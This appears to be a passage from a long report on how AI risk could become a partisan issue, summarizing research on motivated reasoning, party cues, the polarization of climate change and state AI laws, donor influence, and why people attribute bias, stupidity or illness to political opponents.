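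Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strong warning, a 28 per cent reduction in ChatGPT's persuasive effect (margin of error 16 to 40 per cent). The lighter warning reduced the effect by 23 per cent. Without a warning, 34.4 per cent of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 per cent after the strong one. The general message about bias made almost no difference, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, not to the idea that it might be wrong.

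Because the messages were randomly assigned, the warnings must have caused the difference, but they left most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect intact. The experiment covered one short conversation about economics, so a similar warning might have a larger or smaller effect on arguments about AI risk, where people have fewer ways to check what they hear.

### Distrust or identity protection

In the same experiment, participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued back more. If the warnings had worked simply by making participants give less weight to a source they now thought unreliable, they might have written less and dismissed its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the result best fits motivated reasoning, with participants defending their side against an opponent.

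If party loyalty explained the reaction, people with stronger loyalties should have reacted more strongly, but the researchers found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people who disliked the other party more and those who disliked it less. Arguing back can also be a sensible response to a possibly biased source, just as a careful buyer questions a salesman more closely than a friend. The experiment shows that perceived bias reduces persuasion, but it does not show whether caution or loyalty is the reason.

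*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) separates the two more cleanly. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and immigration. For each, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and participants had to judge which.

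Each participant has already said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely, so under Bayes' rule neither message should change her view of whether the source is truthful. Participants nonetheless thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source when it suited their party. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and Thaler found it again with new participants a year later. This is strong evidence of motivated reasoning because the design removes the influence of prior beliefs, which was the main weakness of Kahan's experiments.

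Thaler's result also means that trust and identity partly overlap as explanations. A person who dislikes a report may distrust its source for that reason, then reject the report because of that distrust. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar finding by Avtar and Ballyk, in which people shifted their judgments about a source in whatever direction flattered them.

Almost any response to evidence can look rational if researchers can assume whatever degree of trust would explain it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) sets out the conditions under which partial trust can account for apparent departures from Bayes' rule, and argues that such explanations should come with predictions that further data can test. Before showing people a warning about AI, a survey could ask how likely a company would be to issue one if its model were dangerous, and how likely if it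 were safe. If trust explains people's later reactions, these two answers should predict them, and political party should add little to the prediction. Researchers could also show some participants a warning and others a statement that the company had found no danger. People like Ben should become more worried after the second message, while people protecting a belief that AI is safe should find reassurance in either one.

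A further objection is that people often know which way a new job or town will change their politics. The philosopher Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that the standard theory rules this out, because a belief should already take into account what a person expects to learn. Suppose Ana takes a job at an AI safety institute and expects to be more worried in a year. If she thinks her new colleagues will give her good reasons, she should be more worried already, and if she doesn't, she shouldn't expect to come round to their view. Dorst's longer paper, *Rational Polarization*, applies the objection to the accounts by Jern and colleagues and by O'Connor and Weatherall, though Dorst thinks that predictable polarization can be rational on different assumptions. Differences in trust are thus a better explanation of why a surprising warning divides people than of a gradual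 change that everyone could have foreseen.

### Where distrust comes from and when it is unreasonable

The example took Ben's distrust as given. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) offers a theory of how people acquire such distrust. People rarely find out whether a news source was right about a distant or complicated matter, so they compare its reports with their own reasoning, which they assume is unbiased. If that reasoning is poor, a slight bias in it can produce large differences in trust.

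Suppose a woman's own conclusions about public issues have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth. A perfectly accurate source would then have a correlation of 0.1 with her conclusions. If her conclusions also lean slightly towards her party, with a correlation of 0.05, a source that only repeats the party line will seem half as accurate as a perfect one. A neutral source with a correlation of 0.4 with the truth would have a correlation of 0.04 with her conclusions, so she would trust it less than the partisan source. Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing a wide range of sources does not necessarily help, because she judges them all by the same faulty standard. This is a mathematical result, not a measurement of anyone's trust, but the conditions it describes are common in AI, where few people can check technical claims.

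Distrust is often justified. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that claimed to investigate the health effects of smoking but selectively shared misleading results. Anyone who fully trusted its reports would have been deceived. O'Connor and Weatherall accept that scientists must judge their sources, and object only to scientists distrusting sources for disagreeing with them. They suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others', which is harder to apply but less likely to split a community. This test could also fail if most sources share the same bias or if the unusual one is the first to notice a danger.

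Financial interest is a more direct reason for distrust, but AI companies may profit from reassuring the public as well as from warning it. Anyone who cites a company's financial interest to dismiss its warnings but not its reassurances, or the reverse, needs a reason to think that the interest distorts only one of them.

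## How parties, campaigns and donors turn a risk into a partisan issue

Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters trust that party more than its rivals to handle it. American Democrats have long owned the environment, but neither party owns AI. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 23 per cent of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25 per cent trusted Republicans more, while a majority trusted neither or didn't know.

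An issue that no party has claimed usually becomes partisan in stages. First, a leader or party takes a position, perhaps to please donors or to stand apart from an opponent. Journalists then report the issue as a contest between the parties, and people who had never thought about it learn where their party stands. Many of them adopt the party's view, and its politicians then risk losing votes if they depart from it.

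AI is open to this process because few voters have made it a priority. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, calls AI policy a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance to voters in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), but it was rising in importance faster than any other issue.

### How far supporters follow a leader

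Republicans tend to agree with Republican leaders, but that could be because leaders persuade voters or because voters pick leaders they already agree with. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) separated the two explanations by using Donald Trump's presidential campaign, in which he took both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues.

Researchers at BYU randomly divided a representative sample of 1,300 Americans into three groups and asked for their views on subjects such as immigration, guns and the minimum wage. One group answered without reading anything about Trump. Another first read that Trump held a liberal position on each subject, and the third read that he held a conservative one. In an example from the liberal version, described in BYU's summary *Does political party trump ideology?*, respondents read that Trump supported raising the minimum wage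 to more than $10 an hour, then said whether they did too.

Many people moved towards Trump's stated position, whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow. Conservatives became more likely to support a liberal policy after reading that Trump supported it.

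Each respondent read only one version, so nobody had to contradict themselves, and trusting a leader on an unfamiliar policy can be a sensible shortcut. But if conservative principles had guided their answers, conservatives as a group would not have followed Trump in both directions. The experiment was a single survey, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* built on this design and found that Republicans were less willing to follow Trump in a liberal direction on issues that mattered to them personally, though a conservative statement moved them more on those issues. Since most voters still rank AI low in importance, their views on it are probably among the easier ones for a leader to change.

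Most evidence that party cues shape views on AI itself is indirect. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to want limits on what AI systems produce, for example to make them safer or less biased. Their views matched their parties' public positions, but they may have chosen those parties because they already held such views.

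According to *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that surveys Americans daily, Republican support for developing AI moved above Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed there. Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress the month before but had not yet taken office, so the new government's actions cannot explain the start of the gap. The project suggests that people may welcome a powerful technology more when their own party holds power. Respondents may also have been reacting to the campaign, in which Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI.

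Dislike of the other party can also shape views of a new danger. In *Affective polarization, local contexts and public opinion in America*, Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2021) surveyed Americans in the summer of 2019 and again in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The more people disliked the other party in 2019, the more closely their views of the pandemic and their precautions followed party lines in 2020. Because the dislike was measured before the pandemic, opinions about the pandemic could not have caused it. But people who strongly dislike the other party may also follow politics more closely, and so hear more of their own side's cues.

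The link between dislike and opinion was weaker in places with severe outbreaks, perhaps because people there could judge the danger for themselves. With AI, party cues may similarly count for less when the issue is a data centre nearby. Trump wants more data centres, but majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed new ones in their area, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026).

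Voters can also end up in the party that shares their views without changing their minds. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that American politics realigned from below at least as much as from above. As politicians in the two parties moved apart from the 1970s through the 1990s, voters saw a clear choice and joined the party that matched their existing views. AI could sort voters this way only if they cared a great deal about it, because few people are likely to change party over an issue they rank 30th.

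### How climate change became partisan

The parties took about 20 years to divide over climate change. In 1988, George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and in 1992 he signed the United Nations convention on climate change. By then, members of Congress were dividing more sharply over environmental laws, but voters had not yet followed them on global warming. In Gallup's polls in the late 1990s, just under half of each party's supporters said the effects of warming had already begun.

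President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore, both Democrats, campaigned in the autumn of 1997 for the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after that campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it.

The gap kept growing after George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 and Gore became the best-known advocate of climate action. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about two-fifths of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had begun to have effects. Republican leaders were still divided. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate that year, wanted to cap emissions.

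Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined news coverage from the years in which opinion on climate change divided and found more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. They argue that many Republican voters were reacting against the Democrats they saw calling for action. The finding suggests that a famous advocate from one party can put off the other party's voters even when their own leaders say little. Many other accounts blame Republican politicians and fossil fuel companies for spreading doubt, and companies may still have had an influence that doesn't appear in news coverage, for instance by persuading politicians in private.

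### What made some state AI laws partisan

American parties had no settled positions on AI before 2022, and many early state laws on it passed with votes from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why others did not get votes from both. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey.

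The legislators agreed on general aims. Sixty-five per cent wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about methods and particular uses. Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Fifty-one per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, and for autonomous weapons the figures were 65 and 29 per cent.

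Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a party gap of 10 or 15 points. The evidence that the parties agreed is therefore weaker than the evidence that they disagreed about police and weapons, where the gaps exceed 30 points.

Jacobson and colleagues also traced the debates over AI laws in three states. They identified four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

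| Law | What it did | Main argument for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Transparency | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review interview videos | Privacy and transparency | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers that rely only on AI to choose interviewees report applicants' race | Racial bias | Some Republicans opposed |
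| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems and report the results | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Several social and ethical risks | Support from both parties |

Idaho's bill on risk assessment software shows how the definition of a problem can affect the vote. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Opponents denied that such bias existed, or said that the existing bail system was the greater injustice. The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then emphasized that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and the bill no longer required proof that it was unbiased. Legislators could agree that the public should be able to inspect the software, whatever their views on racism.

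The bill also had an unlikely ally in the bail bond industry, which loses business when courts use software to release more defendants without bail. The head of the industry's trade group, Jeff Clayton, helped to draft and amend the bill. In the survey, Republicans listened more to business than Democrats did, but here an established industry wanted regulation. Bail companies also had more lobbying experience than most AI developers had at the time.

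In Colorado, the two debates drew different witnesses. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the 2021 bill or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified on it. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two industry witnesses opposed it. That bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping", meaning that supporters place a bill in whichever policy area gives it the best chance.

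They say cooperation shrank after 2022 because politicians connected AI with issues that already divided the parties, AI companies organized their lobbying, and agreement on general principles gave way to arguments over stricter rules. Some of the early agreement may also have been shallow. Republicans could accept a duty to inform job applicants because it cost little and implicitly approved the use of AI in hiring, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards tougher law.

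The case studies fit this account but can't confirm it. They end in 2022, and Colorado moved from a party-line vote to a mixed one. They also cover only bills that became law, which excludes any that failed because of partisanship. They are better evidence that one legislature can treat two AI bills very differently within a year.

None of the laws dealt with catastrophic risk. If Jacobson and colleagues are right, a warning about loss of control should start with an advantage, because it describes a new problem instead of adding to an old dispute. The remedies may lose that advantage, because licensing AI developers or halting their work would require the kind of strong government action that divided the legislators in the survey.

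### Beliefs about jobs that either party could use

Fear for jobs could also make AI a partisan issue. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain or lose from AI. The November 2023 survey asked whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how it would affect wages and hiring (Magistro, 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*).

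The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions in similar ways, and found four groups. "Substituters" expect AI to replace workers, while "Complementers" expect it to make workers more capable. "Skeptics" doubt that AI will have its promised effects, and "Uncertains" don't know what to expect. The line between the last two is not very clear, because Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes the Skeptics as people without decisive views.

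Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred to help workers adapt, for example through retraining or wage insurance. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these differences, which already followed party lines.

But the party lines have since moved. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reported that American Substituters leaned Republican and that Democrats were generally optimistic about AI, even when it displaced workers. By the 2026 Harris survey for Axios, 40 per cent of Democrats and 32 per cent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, people's fear for their jobs is evidently not tied to one party.

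Forecasts of how politicians would use these fears also vary. In 2024, Magistro and colleagues worried that Republicans might promote AI as a replacement for immigrant workers, as the Parti Québécois had done in Canada. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects Democrats to campaign against AI and large technology companies over jobs, and Republicans to defend their record on the economy. Both strategies could draw on the belief that machines will replace people.

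### The parties begin to take sides

After returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. The government also renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The main fight since then has been over preemption, the use of federal law to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a preemption measure from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried again later that year and failed (Toscano and Stone, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Trump then signed an executive order telling officials, including the investor David Sacks, to draft a national policy that would place a minimal burden on companies.

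Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argues that Trump's actions made the party lines on AI clearer. Those actions gave Republicans a cue, but many Republican politicians did not follow it. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed preemption and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights". Politico reported that the Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. A Trump adviser told Fortune (2025) that, among leading Republicans, governors were the most worried about a public backlash against AI, at that point more over electricity bills than office jobs.

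Democrats have been divided as well, so a voter who wanted to adopt the party's view would have had trouble identifying it. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, although his own party's legislators had passed it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has since joined the Democratic representative Greg Casar in proposing a ban on superintelligence.

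### What candidates and donors stand to gain

Politicians have less reason to take a party line on AI if their own voters dislike it. Toscano and Stone tested this for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has publicly opposed preemption. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra interviews in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. They told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district supported one of three policies, chosen at random: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres.

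Supporting liability made candidates more popular with both Trump and Harris voters. Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption in the 17 states where Trump had done best in 2024, but favoured such candidates in strongly Democratic states. Republican politicians in safe seats may therefore have more to fear on this issue from their own voters than from Democrats.

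People often misjudge what would change their vote, so the results are a better guide to which positions are popular than to how many votes those positions would move. Protecting children is also unusually easy to support. The experiment varied candidates' views and measured how voters felt about the candidates, so it does not show whether a candidate can change what voters think about AI.

In another part of the survey, respondents read statements by well-known people without learning who had made them. Forty-four per cent agreed with a statement by the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works "against the working man", and 32 per cent agreed with one by Andreessen that it may be the best thing civilization has created. If researchers showed the names to a random half of respondents, they could measure how much agreement comes from the argument and how much from the speaker's party.

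Donors have mostly tried to influence both parties at once. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million. Andreessen's firm was a founding donor. Two former congressmen, one Democrat and one Republican, run a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Both groups back candidates from both parties, so much of their money goes toward influencing which kind of Democrat or Republican wins.

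Political committees trying to influence AI policy can run advertisements that don't mention AI. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York who was running for Congress and had co-written the RAISE Act, an early state law on AI safety. It attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the committee's donors. Voters who saw only that attack would learn nothing about where either party stands on AI. A win or a loss in such a race is poor evidence of what the public thinks about AI, but other politicians may still conclude that writing AI laws is politically dangerous.

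### Whether a mass movement would polarize AI safety

People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about whether to build a mass movement. Groups such as PauseAI organize protests demanding a halt to the most advanced AI development, while other advocates prefer to advise officials and companies quietly.

Critics of a popular AI safety movement fear it would make the issue as partisan as climate change, with one party opposed on principle and Congress deadlocked. They argue that any popular message is likely to sound partisan. An attack on selfish elites may attract populist conservatives but alarm liberals, and conservatives dislike the moralizing tone they hear in climate campaigns. In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a report for AI Impacts, Heninger (2024) argues that the American divide over the environment was not inevitable, so AI campaigners may be able to avoid repeating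 it.

Those who favour a mass movement answer that votes can compete with industry money in a way that quiet advice cannot. They can also point out that much of the public already agrees with them. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) called partisan differences "negligible" in a poll that paired most policies with the strongest objection to them. The institute campaigns for regulation, but other polls have also found that majorities in both parties want more of it. Staying quiet would not keep AI out of party politics either, since Trump, Congress and the donors all took positions without waiting for a mass movement.

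Polarization may not be the main reason for slow action on climate change, which also makes climate change a weaker warning for AI. In July 1997, when Democratic and Republican voters still held similar views on global warming, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Concerns about costs and about whether other countries would do their share were enough to unite both parties. A treaty to halt advanced AI would meet the same two objections even if the American public were united.

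The Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, passed in 2022 despite polarization, without a single Republican vote. In 2025, once Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, they ended or cut short many of its tax credits for clean energy. A party acting alone can pass a law quickly, but the other party can undo it soon after taking power, which is a serious drawback for any limit on AI that has to last for decades.

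A movement might avoid becoming partisan if its members came from both parties. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union and the bail industry both helped the case for the same bill, for very different reasons. Opponents of AI today are at least as varied, and include trade unions, religious conservatives, artists and people who live near data centres. They can unite more easily behind liability for harm to children than behind a halt to AI development, which many of them have no particular reason to want.

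## Why people explain opponents' beliefs by bias, stupidity or illness

People who disagree about a political issue or a new technology usually have an explanation for why their opponents are wrong. Psychologists trace many of these explanations to naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is.

### From disagreement to a charge of bias

Suppose Carla thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and her colleague Dev doesn't. Carla believes she simply looked at the evidence, so she sends Dev the article that convinced her and expects him to agree. Dev reads it and still disagrees. He no longer lacks the information, so Carla begins to wonder what is wrong with his judgment. Perhaps he has money in AI companies or can't face bad news. Meanwhile, Dev has sent Carla an article of his own and is asking similar questions about her.

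Carla's first mistake may have been to assume that one article was enough. *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024) reports that people who had only half the relevant information still thought they had enough, felt fairly competent to decide and assumed that most others would agree with them. Carla and Dev may each know things they haven't thought to tell each other.

People also suspect others of bias more readily than themselves. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin gives two main reasons for this "bias blind spot". First, people check themselves for bias by introspection, but bias often works unconsciously, so they find nothing. Second, naive realism makes anyone who sees things differently seem to have a distorted view. *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) found that participants at every level of education thought existing beliefs influenced other people's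 thoughts and behaviour more than their own.

People also object more to bias that hurts their side than to bias that helps it. In one experiment in *When do we care about political neutrality?*, partisans who noticed that a news item favoured their side were no more eager to have it corrected than partisans who saw no bias.

Inferring bias from disagreement is sometimes reasonable. If Carla has good grounds for being confident in her view, Dev's disagreement is some evidence that something has misled him. But Dev can reason the same way about Carla, and neither can tell from the disagreement alone whose judgment is at fault.

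### How the charge escalates a quarrel

Someone who thinks an opponent is biased sees little point in arguing with him, because he seems unlikely to respond to reasons. She may try pressure instead, such as attacking his credibility. He takes the attack as further evidence that she is biased and responds in the same way. Kennedy and Pronin (2008) called this a "bias-perception conflict spiral" in *When disagreement gets ugly* and tested its steps in a series of studies.

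Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes a study in which participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this had no significant effect. Participants evidently judged her bias by how far her position was from their own.

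Participants then considered how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on a policy they cared about. Some read a psychological profile that portrayed the senator as prone to bias, and others read one that portrayed the senator as objective. Those who read about the biased senator were more inclined to use competitive tactics, such as attacking the senator's credibility, and less inclined to listen and try to understand each point. In a further study, participants judged opponents who used competitive tactics to be more biased than opponents who cooperated. They also had less hope of a peaceful resolution with the competitive opponents and were more inclined to respond to them aggressively.

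The experiments varied perceived bias and tactics directly, so they are good evidence that each can cause the next step. But nearly everyone preferred cooperation overall, and the senator's supposed bias only weakened that preference. Because the experiments tested the steps separately, they can't show how often real quarrels go through all of them. Discussions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, for example, stayed mostly civil despite very wide disagreement.

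### Love on one's own side and hatred on the other

People also explain disagreement by bad motives. In *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, Reeder, Pryor and colleagues (2005) asked Americans and Canadians why President Bush had started the war in Iraq. Opponents of the war attributed more selfish motives to him than supporters did.

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, compared how people explain their own side's part in a conflict with how they explain the other side's. They asked 285 Americans how much love (empathy, compassion and kindness towards its own members) and hate (dislike, hatred and indifference towards the other party) motivated a political party. Each person rated either their own party or the opposing one, from 1 to 7. They also asked 497 Israelis and 1,266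 Palestinians why many people on each side supported violence across the Gaza border, with each motive rated from 1 (certainly not a reason) to 4 (certainly a reason).

| Who judged whom | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Americans on their own party (1–7) | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Americans on the opposing party (1–7) | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis on Israelis (1–4) | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis on Palestinians (1–4) | 2.23 | 3.27 |
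| Palestinians on Palestinians (1–4) | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians on Israelis (1–4) | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three populations thought their own side was motivated more by love than by hate, and thought the reverse of their opponents. Among the Americans, whether people were judging their own party or the other one explained about 23 per cent of the variation in the gap between their love and hate ratings. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, but only 19 per cent of the American sample leaned Republican, so the study could easily have missed a difference between the parties.

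The table also shows that people do not always exaggerate their opponents' hatred. Israelis' rating of Palestinian hatred (3.27) almost matched the Palestinians' own (3.29). The two groups differed mainly over Palestinian love, which Israelis rated more than a point lower than Palestinians did. Palestinians rated Israeli hatred much higher than Israelis did. Neither group's account of itself is necessarily accurate, and Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people answer, whether or not it is an error.

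In another survey, of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal (−0.15). They were also more likely to think that Palestinians could not change (0.27). These correlations are modest, and causation could run in either direction, since someone who already opposes negotiation has a reason to describe the other side as hateful.

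Waytz and colleagues also studied a new group of 331 Americans, offering some of them money for judging the opposing party accurately. Participants who weren't offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those who were offered it gave ratings of 4.35 and 4.70. People can evidently give a more generous account of their opponents when they have a reason to try. But some may have assumed that the "accurate" answer was whatever the other party's members said about themselves, and reported that without believing it. The offer also made participants slightly more optimistic about reaching agreement but did not significantly change their willingness to negotiate.

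### Stupid more than evil

The American columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (Hartman, Hester and Gray, 2022) tested this in four studies with 1,660 Americans. Participants rated how well 12 descriptions fitted each side. Six described people as unintelligent, such as "illogical" and "can't be reasoned with", and six described them as immoral, such as "have bad intentions" and "willing to harm others". The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, with higher numbers being more negative.

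| Participants | Other side unintelligent | Other side immoral | Own side unintelligent | Own side immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 liberals and conservatives | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| About 360 North Carolinians, explaining votes on state amendments | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| 633 Democrats and Republicans from a national sample | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 176 Democrats and Republicans | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

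Liberals and conservatives both judged their opponents more unintelligent than immoral, so Krauthammer was wrong about the difference between the two sides. The average judgments were also milder than "stupid" and "evil" suggest. Most of the ratings for unintelligence were only slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, and most of those for immorality were below it.

Part of the gap may come from the wording, since it is easier to agree that a group is "not thinking clearly" than that it is "willing to harm others". In the first two studies, participants rated even their own side as more unintelligent than immoral. But the gap was larger for opponents in every study, so wording is unlikely to explain all of it. Most of the "unintelligence" descriptions concern how people reason rather than how clever they are. The results therefore fit naive realism well, because an opponent who has the facts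 and still disagrees would seem irrational before seeming immoral.

Results differ between polls with different wording on whether partisans more often see their opponents as immoral or as unintelligent or ignorant. In a Pew survey cited by Hartman and colleagues, 55 per cent of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American, but only 36 per cent called them more unintelligent. Among Democrats judging Republicans, the figures were 47 and 38 per cent. In an Axios poll, however, members of both parties chose "ignorant" for their opponents more often than "evil".

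The study of 176 people also asked what each party thought of the other. Participants expected both parties to have a lower opinion of each other than they really did. Such a meta-perception could help to start the spiral that Kennedy and Pronin describe, because people who expect contempt may respond to it before anyone has shown any. (Whether correcting these beliefs reduces hostility is a separate question.)

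### Illness as an accusation and as an excuse

Jose, Roseman and colleagues (2025), in *Voters' Attributions of Psychopathic Traits to Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton*, asked voters how often the two candidates in the 2016 presidential election showed 17 traits from a checklist that mental health professionals use to assess psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include manipulation and lack of remorse. One of the traits was failing to accept responsibility for their actions. They surveyed 313 people just after Trump's inauguration in 2017 and 297 others just after the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. In the results, 2 means "a little", 3 "sometimes" and 4 "often".

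| | Trump, 2017 | Clinton, 2017 | Trump, 2020 | Clinton, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton voters | 4.24 | 2.08 | 4.37 | 2.12 |
| Trump voters | 2.79 | 3.37 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

Each group of voters saw more psychopathic traits in the candidate it had voted against. A person's vote accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the gap between their ratings of the two candidates in 2017 and 56 per cent in 2020, which is a very large effect. Clinton voters saw a much wider gap than Trump voters did. The study cannot show which group's ratings were more accurate, because the researchers had no clinical assessment of either candidate.

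These voters rated everyday descriptions, so they were not necessarily diagnosing anyone, and people tend to give a politician they dislike bad ratings on almost anything. The study also concerns two famous politicians whose conduct voters had watched for years, not ordinary people who hold an unwelcome opinion. It shows that political loyalty strongly affects whom voters see as disordered, but it is only indirect evidence about how people explain their opponents' beliefs.

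Calling someone ill can also protect one's own side. A week before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, Thomas Mair murdered Jo Cox, a pro-Remain member of Parliament. Police were investigating both a political motive and possible mental health problems. Noor, Kteily and colleagues surveyed 190 British adults on the day of the vote for *‘Terrorist’ or ‘Mentally Ill’*. They asked them to complete the sentence "Thomas Mair is a ___ who killed Jo Cox" and to say whether he was a terrorist or mentally ill. Leave supporters leaned more towards mental illness than Remain supporters did, by half a standard deviation. A difference of that size would put the average Leave supporter further towards illness than roughly two-thirds of Remain supporters.

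A second study by Noor and colleagues found the opposite political pattern. In July 2016, a Syrian refugee blew himself up outside a music festival in Ansbach, Germany, and injured 15 people. Over the following week, the researchers surveyed 278 Germans. Supporters of immigration leaned more towards mental illness as the explanation and opponents more towards terrorism, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Only 43 participants opposed immigration, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Brett Mercier and colleagues found a related double standard in research with more than 2,600 people, according to PsyPost's *People prejudiced towards Muslims perceive mass shooters who are Muslim*. Participants with negative views of Muslims saw Muslim mass shooters as less mentally ill than other mass shooters, but other participants did not.

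Noor and colleagues also ran an experiment with about 500 Americans, because surveys of real attacks cannot show how people react once the motive is clear. Kellogg Insight's *When Do People Label Attackers as Terrorists versus Mentally Ill?* (2018) reports that participants read about "Mr. A", a student who had waved a rifle and shouted at passers-by. Some read that he was heavily involved in politics and others that he had bipolar disorder. Those who read about his politics wanted a harsher punishment. They were also more likely to guess that he had foreign parents or belonged to a minority religion, but mainly if being American mattered a lot to them. When they could not attribute his behaviour to illness, they seem to have protected their group by treating him as an outsider.

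A diagnosis of illness can be both an insult and an excuse because it separates what people do from their reasons. Calling an opponent simply ill makes her arguments seem to need no answer. When a supporter of a cause kills someone, calling him simply ill also makes the crime reflect less badly on the cause.

### The diagnosis of nuclear phobia

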